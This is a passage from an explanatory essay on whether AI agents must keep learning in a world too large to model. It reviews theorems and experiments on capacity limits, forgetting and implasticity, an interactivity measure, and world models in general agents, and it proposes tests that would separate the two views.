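In the right-hand column, an agent with 8 bits would gain almost nothing from more capacity, but in the middle column, doubling an agent's capacity always halves its error.

The second condition is that the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning. Suppose a courier can remember only one road closure at a time. If old closures tend to end, the courier should replace the remembered closure whenever a new one is announced. If closures are permanent and all equally likely to affect a delivery, the courier gains nothing by replacing one with another and might as well remember the first one forever. The best courier then stops learning, even though the world is still too big for the courier's memory. Kumar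 and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is why they need both conditions.

They also prove that an agent's error is the sum of two losses. Forgetting is the loss from dropping useful information that was in memory, and implasticity is the loss from failing to take in useful information from a new observation. A courier who replaces a permanent closure in memory with a new one loses by forgetting, while a courier who ignores the new closure loses by implasticity. Dropping a closure that has ended counts as neither, because it no longer affects future deliveries. Many existing tests instead penalize an agent for forgetting anything it once learned.

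Existing tests have another weakness. In Permuted MNIST, a program learns to recognize handwritten digits, then the tester repeatedly rearranges the pixels, each time changing every image in the same new way, and the program has to learn again. Even an agent with unlimited memory would have to learn each new arrangement, so the test measures how well a program copes with abrupt changes rather than with too little memory.

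Kumar and colleagues took the idea for the first condition from language models, whose error falls as a power law in the amount of computing used to train them. This trend suggests that text meets this condition for a big world. But researchers measured the trend by training models on fixed collections of text, so it isn't evidence that the best model has to keep learning.

### An agent made of its environment

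Limits on an agent's capacity are hard to measure or enforce outside simple models, and forbidding larger agents would rule out one of the main sources of progress in AI. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) therefore places the agent inside its environment, so that the environment is always larger, instead of limiting capacity directly.

Their example of such an environment is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, the same rule sets every cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can contain a computer that runs any program, so an agent can be a finite patch of cells that receives observations and sends actions across its border. For this agent, the rest of the grid is a POMDP with infinitely many states. A patch of 1,000 cells has at most 2^1000 configurations,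 and however large the patch is, there are behaviours it can't produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues then give the agent something to aim for, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "past" and "future" are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and the second K is that length when the program can use the past as input. An agent that repeats one action forever has almost no interactivity, because a very short program describes its future. An agent whose future is random also has almost none, because its past doesn't help describe that future. Interactivity is high only when the future is complicated and the past makes it much easier to describe.

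Suppose an agent records 1,000 random bits from its surroundings and then plays them back. A program that produces the playback without access to the past needs about 1,000 bits, while one that can read the past needs only a short instruction to copy it. The difference, close to 1,000 bits, is the agent's interactivity. An agent with twice the memory could reach about 2,000. More generally, the first theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity an agent can reach, and both depend on the agent's capacity.

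The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since playing back a recording is not really adaptation. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, but they call this a thesis because it is partly philosophical and speculative.

No program can compute K for every sequence, so the score uses prediction errors instead. It compares two copies of the agent's predictor, one frozen now and the other still learning. If the frozen copy's squared errors over the next 100 steps add up to 50 and the learning copy's to 20, the score is 30. To score well, the agent has to behave in ways that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

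The second theorem is that an agent pursuing this score is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have. The claim about learning follows almost directly from how the score works. If the predictor stops learning, both copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the agent's way of acting stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn all there is to learn about it. The theorem shows that there is a goal for which no agent should ever stop learning, but not that delivering parcels or diagnosing patients is one, because success at those tasks doesn't depend on how much the agent is still improving.

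### Linear networks that kept adapting

Lewandowski and colleagues used the score to compare two kinds of neural network. In a deep linear network, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so the whole network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has. A deep ReLU network also sets negative results to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more complicated functions.

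The linear network maintained its score, while the ReLU network's score collapsed. The linear network learned to produce actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a short time, but only one that kept learning could follow it for long. The ReLU network's actions had no pattern that the predictor could learn. Making the linear network deeper raised its score a lot, and making it wider raised it slightly.

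This fits other evidence that deep nonlinear networks can lose their plasticity, the ability to learn new things, after long training. But the agent in this experiment observed only its own actions and had no outside world to predict, so the result can't show that a linear network would adapt better at tasks such as driving or conversation. The predictor was also linear in every run, which may have favoured a linear network, since the agent scored only for patterns that a linear predictor could learn. Depth and width helped here because they let the network change its linear function faster, but they would not help it represent a nonlinear function.

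### The case for learning once

The strongest reason to doubt that machines must keep learning is that a short method can handle a very large number of situations. There are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and nobody could memorize all their products. But the method of multiplication taught in schools fits on a page and works for every pair. An agent that has learned it can multiply new pairs without learning anything more. If driving, programming or medicine has enough structure of this kind, one large model might learn most of it before it starts work.

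The rapid improvement of language models through 2026 supports this view, because developers still fix the weights before release. A fixed model also has practical advantages. Its developer can test it once and expect every copy to start from the same weights, and it can't lose old skills by learning new ones. Neural networks that keep training often lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable", but the experiment with the ReLU network suggests that continual learning still has other unsolved problems.

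His interviewer offered self-driving cars as another counterexample, because some companies train them mainly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers repeatedly compare the simulator with real roads and correct it, so people are doing the continual learning for the car. He would prefer agents that build and correct their own simulators.

A similar reply applies to language models, whose developers keep releasing new versions, trained on newer data and changed in response to failures in the old ones. Only the series of versions tracks the world, and the learning system that produces it includes the developer's staff and computers. The success of these models therefore shows that a machine can be very useful between updates, but not whether updates every few months are as good as continuous ones.

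### What a capable agent must know

Researchers have separately studied how much an agent must know about its environment to act well in it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. Such a model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

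The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can press a stiff button that works 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two goals: raise its left arm and then get at most k successes in 100 presses, or raise its right arm and then get more than k. A competent robot raises the arm that goes with the likelier result. It chooses the right arm when k is small and switches to the left when k reaches about 70, so the researcher can infer that the button works about 70% of the time. A robot without this information in some form couldn't choose well for every k.

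If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9), the limit is 0.2 at the same n and 0.02 at n = 10,001. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs accurate knowledge for long tasks.

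The agent can still be very wrong about rare events. If p is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action needs no model in this sense. It has to know which action is best, but its choices don't narrow down what the probabilities could be.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to reach goals with more steps.

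The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it excludes nearly every agent with bounded access. Cifuentes removed this assumption in 2026 and also allowed agents that act at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. His result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

Cifuentes's theorem holds because his goals refer to the hidden states. An agent may reach such a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible. Its knowledge shows only in that first action, when it has to judge which goal is likelier. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for delay might also make the result false. We can therefore conclude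 less from the theorem than it may seem about agents that can judge their success only by what they observe.

These results don't settle whether a machine should keep learning, because Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment whose probabilities never change. A large enough agent could learn the whole model of such an environment and stop, so the assumption rules out a big world. But if a capable agent needs an accurate model and the world is too complex for it to learn one in advance, it will have to learn at least some of the model while acting. Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion for environments that no agent can feasibly model.

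### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test would compare two copies of the same trained model, one with frozen weights and one that keeps learning. Both would work through the same long series of tasks with the same total memory and computing power. The frozen copy should be able to use its share for a longer context window or stored notes, since otherwise the test would compare learning with having no memory.

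If the tasks depend on recent news, the learning copy may win only because the news is new, and even an agent with unlimited memory would have to learn it. To test the big world hypothesis, the tasks should instead come from a large body of material that doesn't change, such as many years of past records from many hospitals. The models would move from one part of this material to another, as the robot moves along the corridor. If the learning copy still does better, the likely reason is that neither copy can hold everything at once.

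Researchers would have to repeat this comparison with models of increasing size, because a larger frozen model might close the gap. If the learning copy's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models grow, the tasks probably have a solution compact enough to learn once. If the advantage persists at every size tested, that would be evidence for the big world hypothesis, at least for those tasks and sizes.

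In Leung's model of learning with limited memory, an agent's losses eventually vanish if its memory grows faster than the number of possibilities it has to distinguish. If its memory grows no faster than that number, its losses can eventually rise even as its memory gets larger. The second result requires that no small share of the possibilities accounts for most of the probability. If a small share does, the agent can do well by learning those possibilities and ignoring the rest, which is another way for a large world to have a compact solution.

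Nobody has measured these rates for the world as a whole, and they probably differ between tasks. A market becomes more complicated if the other traders get better computers, while the rules of multiplication stay the same, so a trading program is more likely than a calculator to need to keep learning.
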